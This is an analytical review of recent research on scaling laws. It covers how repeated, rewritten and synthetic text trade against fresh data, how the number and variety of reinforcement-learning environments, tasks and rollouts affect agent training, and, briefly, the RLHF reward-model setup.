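Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, give the exchange rate a formula. They add derived tokens to the usual scaling law:

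L = E + A/N^a + B/(D + ηD′)^b

D is the number of fresh tokens and D′ the number of derived ones. The new term η (eta) is the effectiveness of a derived token, which is 1 if it is as good as a fresh token and 0 if it is worthless. To measure η, the researchers trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens and up to 120 billion derived ones. They fitted a scaling law to the single-pass runs to predict the loss that fresh text would produce. For every other run, they solved for the value of η that reproduced the observed loss.

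Effectiveness fell as derived tokens piled up. Let r be the number of derived tokens per fresh token, which for repetition is simply the number of extra passes. The curve that Qin and colleagues chose is

η = (R*/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R*))

Together, r extra passes over a text are worth R* × (1 − e^(−r/R*)) fresh copies of it. If R* is 4, one extra pass is worth 0.88 of a fresh copy, three are worth 2.1 and nine are worth 3.6. With more passes the total approaches 4, so R* is the most that repetition can add.

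The ceiling itself depends on the model and the amount of text:

R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

For repetition, the natural logarithm of K is 10.93, and the exponents ρ and σ are −0.42 and −0.41. Because both exponents are negative, larger models gain less from repetition, as do models that already have a lot of text per parameter.

For a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion fresh tokens, or 20 per parameter, the formula gives an R* of about 4. The predicted loss after a single pass is 2.71. Repeating the text forever would make the 12 billion tokens as useful as 60 billion fresh ones and lower the loss to 2.36. With unlimited fresh text, the same model would reach 2.02, so repetition closes at most about half the gap.

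Most of that improvement comes early. Ten passes over the same text use ten times as much compute as one pass and have the same effect as one pass over 4.6 times as much text. With fresh text, the same result would take only 4.6 times the compute, so repeating old text takes roughly twice as much. Passes beyond the tenth add almost nothing.

The table applies the same constants to larger models, always with 20 fresh tokens per parameter.

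| Parameters | Fresh tokens | R* | Loss after one pass | Lowest loss by repeating | Loss with unlimited fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 4.0 | 2.71 | 2.36 | 2.02 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1.5 | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.69 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.6 | 1.61 | 1.60 | 1.52 |

The last row uses Chinchilla's model size and amount of training text. If the formula held at that scale, endless repetition would be worth about 0.8 trillion extra tokens and would barely change the loss. Commercial developers, who use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, would gain even less. At 200 tokens per parameter, R* for the largest model would be about 0.2.

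These two lower rows extrapolate far beyond the fit, whose largest model had 600 million parameters. Qin and colleagues tested how well the formula extrapolates by fitting it only to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and predicting the loss of the larger ones. The typical error was about 8% of the loss. At a loss of 2.4, that is about 0.2, more than half the benefit of repetition in the 600-million-parameter example. I trust the direction of the trend much more than an R* of 0.6.

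The trend also turns up in other groups' experiments.

### Rival laws for scarce text

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues proposed an earlier law in which R* is a constant. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out that under such a law, repetition can become useless but never harmful, even though overfitting can raise the loss. They count repeated tokens as fresh and then add a penalty. In its simplest form, the penalty is a constant multiplied by the number of extra passes and by the number of parameters per unique token.

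This changes the model size and number of passes that developers are advised to use. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the 2023 law predicts the lowest loss for a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven passes over the data. With the penalty, the predicted best is 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one reached a lower loss, 2.88 compared with 2.96.

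Qin and colleagues' formula, like the 2023 law, does not allow for harmful repetition, while Lovelace and colleagues' main law includes a penalty for it. Weight decay probably explains the difference. Qin and colleagues searched for good weight decay values, while Lovelace and colleagues fitted their main law at the usual 0.1. When they raised it to 1.0, the penalty shrank by about 70%.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that scarce text hurts large models more, even after tuning weight decay for each model. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, cutting the supply from 400 million tokens to 100 million raises the loss by the same amount at every model size, but in Xu and colleagues' experiments the increase grew with model size.

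Xu and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with claims about saving data. Diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden words, had seemed to need less text than ordinary models. Xu and colleagues saw this too at the usual weight decay, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, and the advantage had largely disappeared. Training an ordinary model on an extra copy of each passage with some words hidden still gave a smaller gain, equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

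*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) adds the price of text to the calculation. When text is free, the paper's law gives the usual best split. As text gets more expensive, the best plan uses less of it and makes more passes over it.

### Rewriting the text

Rewriting a page at least gives the model new sentences. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) again used a budget of 200 million tokens, and used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to rewrite each page up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. They trained 300-million-parameter models on a mixture of originals and rewrites, then measured the loss on ordinary web text.

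The loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41, equivalent to having 1.48 times as much real text, but had nearly stopped falling by 32 rewrites per page. Joining all the rewrites of a page into one long document, with the original at the end, raised the gain to 1.64 times. Another method cuts the original into pieces and inserts a generated explanation of how each piece leads to the next. It reached 1.80 times and showed less sign of levelling off. As with ensembles, these further gains came from using a better algorithm on the same pages.

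Qin and colleagues are much less hopeful about rewriting at scale. They also fitted their formula to paraphrases and found that the ceiling drops steeply with model size. At 20 tokens per parameter, their constants give an R* of about 0.7 for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.03 for a 7-billion-parameter one, so a large model with plenty of text would gain essentially nothing from paraphrases.

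The best evidence on the other side comes from Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. Unlike Qin and colleagues, they charge for the compute that rewriting takes. A rewriter with N_r parameters needs about 2N_r operations to read each token and another 2N_r to write one. If a share s of the D training tokens are rewrites, the total bill is

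C = 6ND + 4N_r × s × D

Their law keeps the usual penalties for a finite model and finite text, but makes the irreducible loss E depend on s. When natural text is scarce, it also includes Lovelace and colleagues' penalty for repetition.

In their first experiment, natural text was plentiful. It came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, rewrote pages as mathematical explanations, lists of questions and answers, tables or tutorials. They scored the models on Paloma, a set of 16 text sources that includes news, Wikipedia, social media and program code. The score is the loss in bits per byte of text, instead of per token.

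The best share of rewritten text rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22 FLOP, largely because rewriting takes less compute relative to training as models grow. At the smaller budget, the best model has about 290 million parameters, and producing a rewritten token takes four times as much compute as training on it. That falls to only about 5% as much at the larger budget, where the best model has 22 billion parameters.

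Roberts and colleagues predicted the 32% from runs with at most a thirtieth of the compute. They then trained four models at 10^22 FLOP, with 0%, 32%, 50% and 100% rewrites. The 32% model did best, at 0.983 bits per byte against 1.061 for natural text alone, and its loss was within 1.1% of the forecast.

Qin and colleagues' formula allows no such gain at 22 billion parameters, but the two groups measured different things. Qin and colleagues tested their models on held-out pages from the collection they had trained on. The gain here was measured on Paloma, which contains much that FineWeb-Edu lacks. Nearly half of the average gain came from two of Paloma's 16 sources, a set of programs in a hundred languages and a mixed collection called RedPajama. On C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, the score went from 0.827 to 0.828. For C4, Wikipedia and one other web collection, the best share of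 rewrites was zero at every budget. Rewriting may help a large model little with the kind of text it already has, but a lot where the rewriter can add information that the text lacks.

The results by subject fit this reading. SmolLM2 had trained on large collections of code and mathematics, and for those subjects the best share of rewrites rose to 100%. At 10^22 FLOP, a model trained only on rewrites scored 0.53 on code, against 1.04 with natural text. For general question answering, the best share levelled off at an estimated 77%.

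There is no single multiplier to be had from these figures. Rewrites lower the loss on Paloma by about the same amount at every budget, but as the curve flattens, the same drop in loss is worth more and more compute. At 10^22 FLOP, the fitted curves imply that natural text alone would need five times as many tokens, or roughly 30 times the compute, to match the mixture. From about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, natural text could not match it with any amount of compute, and the compute-equivalent gain would be infinite. (Another fit puts this point at 2 × 10^24, so the numbers are very loose.)

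### Who pays for the teacher

The factor of 30 is incomplete because Roberts and colleagues count the compute for running SmolLM2 but not for training it. Training took about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or eleven times the compute budget of the 22-billion-parameter model. SmolLM2 also learned from 11 trillion tokens, and some of what it learned from them passes to the new model through the rewrites.

The efficiency figure for DistilBERT had the same gap. The 22-billion-parameter model beat its rewriter on 10 of Paloma's 16 sources, so a rewriter's ability is not a strict upper limit. But the model trained only on natural text beat it on six of those 10. On average, SmolLM2 was still slightly ahead, at 0.972. Counted as a whole, the chain used twelve times the compute to get a score that the rewriter had already reached.

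Whether to count the compute used to train an existing model depends on the purpose. A developer who can download SmolLM2 for free and use it for many training runs may reasonably ignore the compute that went into it. A forecaster estimating how fast the best models can improve may need to count it, because the most advanced developer has no better model to learn from.

Distillation can also work without any outside text. Kim and colleagues trained eight 300-million-parameter models on the same 200 million tokens, had the ensemble generate text, and trained a new model of the same size on both the real and the generated text. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, lower than the 3.43 they estimated for a single infinitely large model. This method takes a lot of compute, for nine training runs and for generating the text, but it lets a developer who is short of text get more out of a fixed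 supply.

### Rewriting without a stronger teacher

Roberts and colleagues' second experiment is closer to a leading developer's situation. They limited the natural text to 5 billion tokens. Before training each model, they trained a rewriter of the same size with one pass over that text. A model that has only been pre-trained doesn't follow instructions, so they showed the rewriter 4,000 examples of rewriting by GLM-5.2, a much stronger model. These examples totaled 7 million tokens, equal to about 0.14% of the natural text.

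Rewrites helped at every model size tested, up to 3 billion parameters. With compute for 24 passes over the natural text alone, the 3-billion-parameter model overfitted badly and ended at 1.512 bits per byte, though its best saved version scored 1.241. A mixture with 71% rewrites reached about 1.165 for the same total compute, including the compute for rewriting. With compute for only three passes, the best share of rewrites was 13%, so rewriting became more useful as repetition helped less.

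The examples from GLM-5.2 may have added a little outside knowledge. When Roberts and colleagues gave one rewriter fuller instruction training instead, scores improved further, and 80% of the improvement came from the code collection and RedPajama, which hints that knowledge of code came from outside. But a stronger rewriter helped little. With the best mixture, using the 3-billion-parameter rewriter for a 1-billion-parameter model closed at most 22% of the gap between the two model sizes.

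The models that only repeated text may also have been a weak comparison, because Roberts and colleagues adapted one reference recipe to all their runs, and Kim and colleagues had shown how much careful tuning against overfitting can achieve. In their 2026 work on long documents, Kim and colleagues tuned their baseline thoroughly, and rewriting still helped. However, their rewriter was far stronger than the model it taught, so the student may only have been catching up with its teacher. That would not easily explain why rewrites from the same Llama model helped a student five times larger even more.

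Together the two experiments are fairly good evidence that a model can gain from rewrites of its own training text, but not that the gain is unlimited. Roberts and colleagues' fitted curves have a lower floor with rewrites than without for three of the four model sizes. For the fourth, the floors are equal, and rewriting only avoided the damage from too many repeats.

### Training on model output alone

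Researchers have warned that models trained on the output of other models can get steadily worse, a problem known as model collapse. For example, suppose a word makes up one in a million of the words in real text, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates a million words. The word has a 37% chance of never appearing. If it doesn't appear, a new model trained only on that output can't learn the word, and neither can later models trained only on the new model's output. Over many generations, rare words, facts and styles drop out, while later models copy any errors.

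Keeping the real text in the mixture prevents this collapse, since every new model is trained on the rare word again. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model generate text without any prompt, then trained a new model of the same size on this text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model reached a loss of about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size.

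Rewriting has a further safeguard because each rewrite starts from a real page. Even so, training on rewrites alone usually works less well than mixing them with natural text. In Roberts and colleagues' experiment with 5 billion tokens, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 1.264 on rewrites alone, worse than the 1.241 from repeating natural text and stopping training early. Mathematics and code were exceptions when SmolLM2 did the rewriting, but SmolLM2 had been trained on far more of both than the natural text contained.

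### Can computation add information?

According to a well-known argument, none of this should work. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that processing data cannot increase the information it carries about its source. If a rewriter learned only from a fixed set of pages, its rewrites may add random noise but no new information about the world. A student that already has the pages should therefore gain nothing from the rewrites.

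The theorem is correct, but it doesn't limit how much work it takes to extract the information. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine the best move in every position. A player who knows the rules can still learn a great deal from a book of openings, because working out those moves from the rules would take far too long. Training is limited too, and a model misses much of what a text implies even after ten passes over it. Using compute to rewrite the text can put some of this into a form that the next model learns more easily.

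Kim and colleagues connect one of their results to epiplexity, a recent measure of how much structure a learner with limited compute can find in data. Their long documents worked best with the original page at the end, where the model had to predict it from the simpler versions. This may be because reconstructing a detailed page from a summary requires knowing what such pages tend to contain, while summarizing the page is fairly easy.

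Computation can add usable information to a fixed text, up to the limit of what the text implies. Better methods can get closer to that limit, and nobody knows how far today's models are from it. But a fact that the text neither states nor implies, such as the result of an experiment that nobody has written up, will be missing from every rewrite of the text, so a model can only learn it from new data.

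## Whether compute can stand in for more varied training environments

A training environment can supply facts that rewriting existing text cannot. When a model edits a copy of a software project and runs the tests, the results depend on what the code does, even if nobody has written them down. Each further attempt requires only more compute, so it seems that a developer with enough chips could produce unlimited training data.

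A model that makes a thousand attempts in one environment sees the same tools and rules every time. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* that more experience in a fixed environment cannot replace experience in new ones. They distinguish a new task, which changes only the goal, from a new environment, which changes the rules. Their paper is a position paper, so the measurements have to come from other work.

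### One round of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the scores of its own attempts. Suppose the task is to repair a faulty date function in a copy of a software project. The model makes eight attempts, called rollouts, reading files, editing code and running commands in each. A verifier then runs the project's tests and scores each rollout 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm compares each score with the average of the eight, then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions in above-average rollouts more likely and those in below-average ones less likely.

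If two of the eight rollouts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight succeed, or all eight fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the task. A task is therefore useful only while the model sometimes solves it and sometimes doesn't.

Extra rollouts help when a model rarely solves a task, because they make it more likely that at least one succeeds. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a task, eight rollouts have an 8% chance of including a success, and 64 have a 47% chance. On a task that the model always solves, extra rollouts make no difference. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues studied how many rollouts to use per problem, with a fixed set of mathematics problems. The best number grew with the compute budget and then levelled off, and it levelled off sooner when the set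 of problems was smaller. So more compute can get more out of the tasks a developer already has, up to a point that depends on how many tasks there are.

### The ceiling and the climb

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out how performance grows with compute in this kind of training. They trained models on about 52,000 mathematics problems and measured the success rate on 1,000 others from the same collection. Against the logarithm of compute, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

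R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the success rate rises. If R₀ is 0.25, A is 0.61 and B is 2, the success rate is 0.43 at C_mid, 0.54 with twice that compute and 0.59 with four times as much. Any further compute can add only about 0.02 in total.

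Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the rest of the run, up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

Some changes to the training method raise the ceiling and others only speed up the climb.

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A newer formula for turning scores into updates | Higher ceiling |
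| Larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Longer reasoning before each answer | Higher ceiling, slower climb |
| More problems in each update | Higher ceiling, slower climb |
| Producing new rollouts while the model is still updating | Faster climb |

The division is less clear than the table suggests. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe, then found that undoing any single choice barely changed the ceiling and mostly slowed progress toward it.

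The formula applies to a "fixed model and training data", and in the experiments more compute meant going over the same problems again. The ceiling is therefore a limit on what compute can do with one collection of problems and one method. As with scarce text, a better method can raise the limit without any new data. But the study did not vary the environments, so it does not show how much the ceiling depends on them.

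Training on more problems of the same kind may not improve a model much. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 25,000 real coding problems and then on 81,000. Progress levelled off early both times. They also compared two sets of 20,000 synthetic problems. One set came from a single environment, in which the model writes a program to match given inputs and outputs. The other came in equal parts from four environments, the first one plus three in which the model predicts a program's output, finds an input that produces a given output, or finds an input that makes a test fail.

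Training in four environments gave clearly better results on tests of mathematics, which neither set of environments covered. On coding tests, the model trained in four environments did slightly worse with one try at each problem and better with ten.

### Same compute, 14 points apart

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same 8-billion-parameter model twice with equal numbers of rollout tokens and equal FLOP. The two runs differed in how they divided the data budget among environments, tasks and rollouts, and their success rates ended 14 percentage points apart. A forecaster who knew only the compute would have predicted the same result for both. (The runs also differed in how much feedback the model got along the way, so the environments may not explain the whole gap.)

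To separate the effects, He and colleagues varied one quantity at a time by a factor of 32. In the environment experiment, they went from 8 environments to 256 while keeping the same 10,240 tasks, about two million rollouts and 1,000 updates. The model therefore visited each environment 32,000 times when there were 8 and 1,000 times when there were 256.

They convert the success rate p into a loss, L = −ln p, so a success rate of 37% is a loss of 1. The law they fit has the same form as the one for text:

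L = L∞ + a/Environments^0.41 + b/Tasks^0.26 + c/Rollouts^0.11

"Rollouts" is the number of attempts at each task in each environment. L∞ is the loss that remains with unlimited data, and a, b and c are constants. The exponents are for mathematics and coding. They differed somewhat in other domains and with other models, but in all 21 settings that He and colleagues tried, environments had the largest exponent and rollouts the smallest.

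Doubling the number of environments multiplies the environment term by 2^−0.41, or about 0.75. The table gives the same calculation for all three quantities. Its last column uses a made-up example in which L∞ is 0.1 and each term starts at 0.3, which gives an initial success rate of 36.8%.

| Doubled quantity | Fall in its term | Increase needed to halve the term | New success rate in the example |
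|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 25% | 5.4-fold | 39.6% |
| Tasks | 16% | 14-fold | 38.7% |
| Rollouts | 7% | 545-fold | 37.6% |

Even this comparison overstates the benefit of more rollouts, because only the rollout experiment used more tokens as it grew. When He et al. equalized tokens or FLOP, the exponent for rollouts fell to 0.07 or 0.08, while the other two exponents hardly changed.

Extra rollouts shrink only the third term. In the example, matching the gain from doubling the number of environments takes 13 times as many rollouts, and matching the gain from quadrupling it takes 175 times as many. With infinitely many rollouts the third term disappears, but the other two still add 0.6 to the loss, so the success rate can't rise above 50%. Using a larger model has the same limitation, because model size is a separate term in the law. The text penalty in Chinchilla's scaling law set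 a floor on the loss in the same way.

He and colleagues attribute the difference to what a model can learn from each kind of data. More rollouts of a known task in a known environment give a more reliable estimate of which actions work there. They don't show the model what to do when a tool returns its results in a different format or keeps no record of what happened in the previous step.

The formula still treats the three quantities as more independent than they are. It implies that doubling the number of tasks always cuts the task term by 16%, but He and colleagues found that adding tasks brought almost no gain when there were few environments. Adding a correction term that links tasks and environments raised the share of variance explained from 93% to 98%.

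They also tried to merge environments, tasks and rollouts into a single "effective data" number, which is about as direct a test of that idea as anyone has made. The best weighted sum counted an environment as 4.2 tasks and gave rollouts a weight of only 0.04. It did rather badly, explaining 83% of the variance compared with 97.8% for three separate terms, and its weights changed from one domain to another.

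### How far to trust the exponents

The paper's own calibration run fits these results poorly. Before the main experiments, He and colleagues measured how success changed along each axis so they could choose fixed values for the other two. Quadrupling the environments from 64 to 256 raised success from 28.1% to 31.2%. With an exponent of 0.41 and their estimate of 0.1 for L∞, it should have risen to about 47%. Quadrupling the rollouts from 2 to 8 raised success by 5.2 points, compared with 3.1 points for the environments. The other settings may have differed in the calibration run, but that would have to explain a gap of about 16 points.

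So the sizes of the exponents deserve little weight, and their ranking needs support from other evidence. A simpler experiment in the same paper provides some, and it doesn't require a fitted curve.

In mathematics and coding, all the environments were versions of one Python tool server. One version keeps variables between calls, another clears them, and one cuts off its output after 200 characters. He and colleagues call these differences in structure, and they call a different code repository, app or website with its own contents a new world. To compare the two, they kept compute constant and the total number of software environments at 64, and replaced structural variants with new repositories. The model's success rate on unseen repositories rose from 18.0% with one repository in 64 versions to 26.1% with eight repositories in eight versions each. Training on apps gave a similar rise,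 from 28.1% to 36.5%.

These experiments gave an estimated exponent of 0.44 for worlds and 0.28 for structures, about the same as for tasks. Near the middle of the tested range, doubling the number of worlds had about the same effect as tripling the number of structural variants. The exponent for changing only an environment's contents, such as its starting state, was 0.07.

Some uses don't require new training environments. Zhang and colleagues accept that if a model will always work with the same tools under the same rules, more tasks in that setting may bring most of the benefit. An AI company that mainly wants help with its own research could train a model in copies of its codebase. How well that works presumably depends on how much the research changes.

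### Apple's 849 models

The most thorough evidence on variety comes from *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, by Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple (2026). The researchers had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write 64 simulated apps for purposes such as shopping, finance and messaging. The apps contain 10,472 functions for a model to call. Gemini also wrote the tasks, each with an instruction, a starting database, a verifier and a sample solution. Their pipeline, SynthAPI, kept a task only if the verifier rejected the starting database and accepted the result of the sample solution.

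SynthAPI can vary the number of apps, tasks per app and databases per task, as well as the amount of distracting data in each database. The researchers generated 458,752 tasks and trained 849 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on different selections of these tasks. They scored the models on AppWorld, an existing test with other simulated apps, and on new apps from SynthAPI.

With a budget of 64 to 512 tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model did best when trained on eight apps, perhaps because it could learn those few properly. With 4,096 or more tasks, 64 apps were clearly best, and the curve for eight apps levelled off much lower. The compute-equivalent gain from going from 8 apps to 64 is therefore below one at small scale and grows with compute, becoming infinite where the 64-app score passes the eight-app ceiling. In contrast, the multiplier for a fixed web-text filter shrinks as compute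 grows.

Their scaling law multiplies two S-shaped factors:

score = ceiling(apps × databases per task × distracting data) × progress(tasks per app)

More variety raises the best performance a model can reach, and more tasks per app bring the model closer to it. To test the law, Szot and colleagues fitted it without the quarter of runs that used the most compute, some of which used 16 times more than any run in the fit. On a scale from 0 to 1, the law's average error on the excluded runs was 0.0285. A law based only on the number of tasks had an average error of 0.1706, six times as much, and using tokens or FLOP instead of tasks did not reduce the error.

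The practical benefit was smaller, at least for the largest model. One selection of 32,768 tasks used 32 apps with 1,024 tasks each. Another of the same size used 64 apps with 128 tasks each, four databases per task and more distracting data. On the harder part of AppWorld, switching from the first selection to the second raised the success rate from 38.4% to 45.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 53.0% to 56.2% for the 9-billion-parameter model. The 27-billion-parameter model's success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 74.1%.

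Quantity also helped, even with the same 64 apps. When Szot and colleagues used all 458,752 tasks and went over them four times, the 9-billion-parameter model reached 77.0%.

These 849 models learned by imitating GLM-5.2, a much larger model, because reinforcement learning would have cost too much. GLM-5.2 made up to four attempts at each task, and the smaller models learned from its first successful one. The study is good evidence that variety in the data matters, but it doesn't test whether a model could make up for a lack of variety with more rollouts of its own. Szot and colleagues also tested the law with only one pipeline.

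The two October studies disagree about how much varied content helps. He and colleagues found that new starting states helped very little, while in the SynthAPI law a second database for each task raises the ceiling as much as a second set of apps. That equality is an assumption in the SynthAPI formula, which multiplies the number of databases by the number of app sets, although separate experiments did find a benefit from more databases. The kind of test probably matters too. Much of the difficulty in AppWorld lies in finding the right record among many, so practice with different databases should help there, whereas a Python tool server has no such records to search.

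The disagreement matters because new content and changes to the harness are much easier to produce than new worlds. The harness is the software that connects a model to its environment and manages its instructions, tools and memory. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) designed three versions of each of five harness components, giving 243 possible combinations, and trained models with 18 of them while keeping the tasks and environments the same. On three tests that used harnesses the models had not trained with, training with 18 harnesses instead of one raised average success from 29.8% to 39.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.3% to 42.8% for a 30-billion-parameter one. A few hours of programming can evidently supply some of the variety that models need, and a language model could do that programming.

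### Pricing synthetic environments

If compute can produce environments, it matters less that rollouts are a poor substitute for them. A developer can use part of its compute budget to generate environments and the rest to train in them. He et al. make this argument themselves and try to work out the best split between the two.

They first measure how much a synthetic example is worth compared with a real one. Under the law, a collection of D_r real environments and D_s synthetic ones is equivalent to D_r + κD_s real ones, where κ (kappa) is the discount factor. For the best generator they tested, κ was 0.71 when the collection was half synthetic, so 100 real and 100 synthetic environments count as 171 real ones. κ was between 0.51 and 0.57 for synthetic tasks, and between 0.31 and 0.42 for synthetic rollouts.

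He and colleagues attribute this order to how strictly each product is checked by something outside the model. A synthetic environment is a program, so an interpreter catches many of its faults. A synthetic task is checked only for whether a program can verify its answer. A rollout follows the model's own tendencies and repeats its mistakes.

The discount of 0.71 may compare two kinds of synthetic environment, rather than synthetic environments with "real" ones. The test took place in mathematics and coding, where the 256 environments came from a generator, according to the paper's inventory.

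The second ingredient is cost. Generating an environment cost $4.10 and generating a task $0.18, which comes to $5.80 and $0.33 per real equivalent after the discount. Doubling a stock of 256 environments would then cost about $1,500, and doubling 10,240 tasks about $3,400. (What AI companies pay people to build environments is another matter.)

With exponents, discounts and costs, a developer can calculate the best allocation for any compute budget. The published recipe is

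Environments ∝ C^0.34, Tasks ∝ C^0.27, Rollouts ∝ C^0.13, Model size ∝ C^0.26

A developer with ten times the compute should therefore use 2.2 times as many environments, 1.9 times as many tasks, 1.3 times as many rollouts per task and a model 1.8 times as large.

These exponents don't follow from the paper's equations. In its cost model, the costs of environments, tasks, rollouts and model size add up. If none of them grows more than 2.2-fold, the total cost can't either, and most of a tenfold budget would be left over. The exponents are also in the wrong order. At the best allocation, an extra dollar must lower the loss equally wherever it is spent, and in the paper's own solution each quantity grows in proportion to x^(1/(1+α)), where α is the quantity's exponent in the loss and x rises with the budget and is the same for all quantities. A larger α means slower growth, because the gains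 from increasing that quantity shrink faster. Rollouts should therefore grow fastest and environments slowest.

The main evidence for the recipe is an experiment in which he and colleagues fitted it to small runs with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, then used it to plan a run with a 14-billion-parameter model and at least four times as much compute. They predicted a success rate of 51.7% and measured 51.3%. With the same budget, putting nearly everything into rollouts gave 42.9%, and treating all data as one quantity and dividing it equally gave 47.3%.

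Using the right mix had the same effect as multiplying compute by between 1.4 and 1.7. That is a modest difference, which a forecaster who tracks compute over several orders of magnitude could tolerate. However, the three strategies were within about a point of each other at small budgets, and the gap widened as compute grew. Nobody has measured it at the scale of frontier models.

The best-proportions argument for a single number applies here too if a good mix exists for every budget and environments remain available at about the same price.

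### Where the supply might end

One limit is the share of synthetic data. He and colleagues added more and more of it until success fell 5% below what real data alone achieved, and they call the ratio of synthetic to real data at that point the collapse ratio. It was 9.4 for environments, 3.4 for tasks and 1.4 for rollouts. Success with synthetic environments peaked at a ratio of 2.4. If these figures hold elsewhere, a generator can multiply a stock of real environments several times over but can't replace it. The figures come from particular generators, and a better one might do better.

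Structural variety can also run out. The generators combined four kinds of interaction, four families of tools, three formats for results and eight sets of rules about states and errors, for a total of 384 different structures. The recipe for the 14-billion-parameter model called for 500 environments, so He and colleagues had to make the last 116 by reusing structures in different worlds. As they note, adding more structures requires designing new kinds of variation, which more compute for the same generator won't provide.

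New worlds have no such ceiling, but they were scarce in these experiments. The software environments came from only 11 repositories, and He and colleagues write that they were limited by availability, not their budget. They calculate that acquiring a new world is the best use of money if it costs no more than roughly $40, but suspect that a repository with working tests costs more.

Whether AI systems can build worlds themselves is probably the most important open question here. SynthAPI suggests they can. Gemini wrote all 64 of its apps without internet access, and people supplied little more than the instructions and a list of eight app categories. Each app has its own code and contents, so it would count as a new world by He and colleagues' definition. After training on the full collection, the 9-billion-parameter model solved 77.0% of AppWorld's harder tasks, up from 26.4%.

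But the models that wrote the apps and solved the tasks were far stronger than the models that learned from them. A frontier developer has no stronger model to learn from, which is also a problem with rewritten text. Szot and colleagues add that their apps lack the depth of real ones, such as long email chains, and AppWorld is also a simulation. The evidence would be more convincing if a frontier model improved at real work after training in environments it had built alone. The models in He and colleagues' main experiments had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, and a larger model may already have picked up many of the tools and rules that a small one has to learn from varied practice.

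### Does every environment have a scaling law?

All these estimates assume that performance in an environment improves smoothly enough for a curve to describe it. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) doubt that this holds for environments in general, although their own predictions worked well. They trained small networks to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They used runs of up to 10^17 FLOP to predict the best network size at 10^18 FLOP, with an error of 31% in Starpilot and 3% in Craftax. A run with 10^19 FLOP then set a record in Craftax, scoring 54.0% of the maximum, up from 20.6%, though it also used over 30 times as much game experience.

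Average game scores extrapolated poorly because they don't rise steadily as a player improves. Zheng and colleagues instead rated the networks by how often one outscored another in the same game, much as chess players are rated. These ratings rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute.

Craftax also showed an exception. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10^14 and beat it again at 10^15. The rules of the game probably explain this. On most levels a player must defeat eight enemies to open the way down, but on the first level the way is already open, though hard to reach. The networks first learned to fight, which brings quick rewards. They later learned to reach the dungeon below and stopped fighting on the way. The new skill replaced the old one, so it needed little extra capacity, and the smaller network benefited from getting more practice for the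 same compute.

A forecaster who had fitted a curve only to runs around that point would have concluded that larger networks perform worse. Zheng and colleagues use this evidence to argue against the existence of scaling laws for arbitrary environments. They tested only one learning algorithm and trained their networks from scratch, whereas a language model already has many skills before such training begins. Training in hundreds of environments at once may also smooth out such irregularities, which are unlikely to occur at the same point in every environment. But a smooth average can include skills that have stalled or got worse, so a developer who needs one of those skills can't use the average to predict it.

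## Human feedback, AI judges and automatic checkers

A program could score every attempt in those environments. No program can tell whether a summary is clear or advice is tactful, so developers ask people to judge such tasks. Their judgments can improve a model a great deal, as InstructGPT's large gain in following instructions showed. But people read slowly, and reinforcement learning can require millions of scored attempts.

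### Turning comparisons into a score

The usual solution is a reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes the standard procedure, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, a language model learns from example answers written by people. Next, people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Finally, the language model trains by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's output as its score.

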